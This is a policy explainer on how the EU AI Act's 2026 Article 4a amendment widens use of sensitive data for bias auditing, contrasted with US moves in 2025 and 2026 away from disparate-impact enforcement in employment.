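### European law in December 2026

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026 to let more organisations use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The change took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

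Auditors need such data to compare results between groups, but European data-protection law restricts its use. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. The new Article 4a keeps that exception and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The maker of a text-embedding model can therefore use the exception, for instance to test how the model ranks real résumés.

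The permission applies only where the processing is strictly necessary, and it comes with conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
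- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions could make audits harder. The ban on access by other parties may make it hard to hire an outside auditor, and a company that deletes its data after one correction will need to collect more to check the next version. But a leaked file of employees' ethnic origins or illnesses could do serious damage. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the "strictly necessary" limit to remain. The limit did remain, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, still argues that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

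An annotated copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lists the sensitive categories of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, genetic and some biometric data, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't on the list, so a company that wants to compare results for women and men needs only an ordinary legal basis for using their data. The new article matters more for race, disability and religion, and for checking combinations such as Black women.

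Article 4a allows the newly included organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. Another part of the Act does require it of providers of high-risk systems, but the amendment postponed that duty. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028.

### US federal policy

American policy has moved away from checking effects. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, announced that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact. According to a letter of protest from Representative Bobby Scott, the EEOC was following an executive order from President Trump.

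In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that would make such cases much harder to win. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, the opinion treats hiring procedures as "presumptively job-related" and would hold employers liable only for those with no plausible connection to the job. A group of former agency leaders replied that this contradicts Title VII and Supreme Court precedent. The standard would matter a great deal for hiring software, because a program that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job description has at least a plausible connection to the job, whatever its results for women.

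The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule and tell employers how to justify a test with unequal results. By October 2026, it had sent the plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reports, and other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

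Another proposal would stop requiring large employers to report the race and sex of their workforce to the US government. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the commission's 2–1 vote only began the process and that employers must keep reporting until there is a final rule. Companies could still keep their own figures if the rule passes, but they would have one less reason to collect them. The EU, by contrast, is making it easier to gather the evidence needed to find bias.

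None of this changes the statute. The National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026) makes the same point about the withdrawal of guidance on voluntary affirmative action, which also left Title VII's protections unchanged. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue over it themselves, though the courts may narrow it. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October 2026 that a disparate impact case was on its way to the Supreme Court and could affect employment law.
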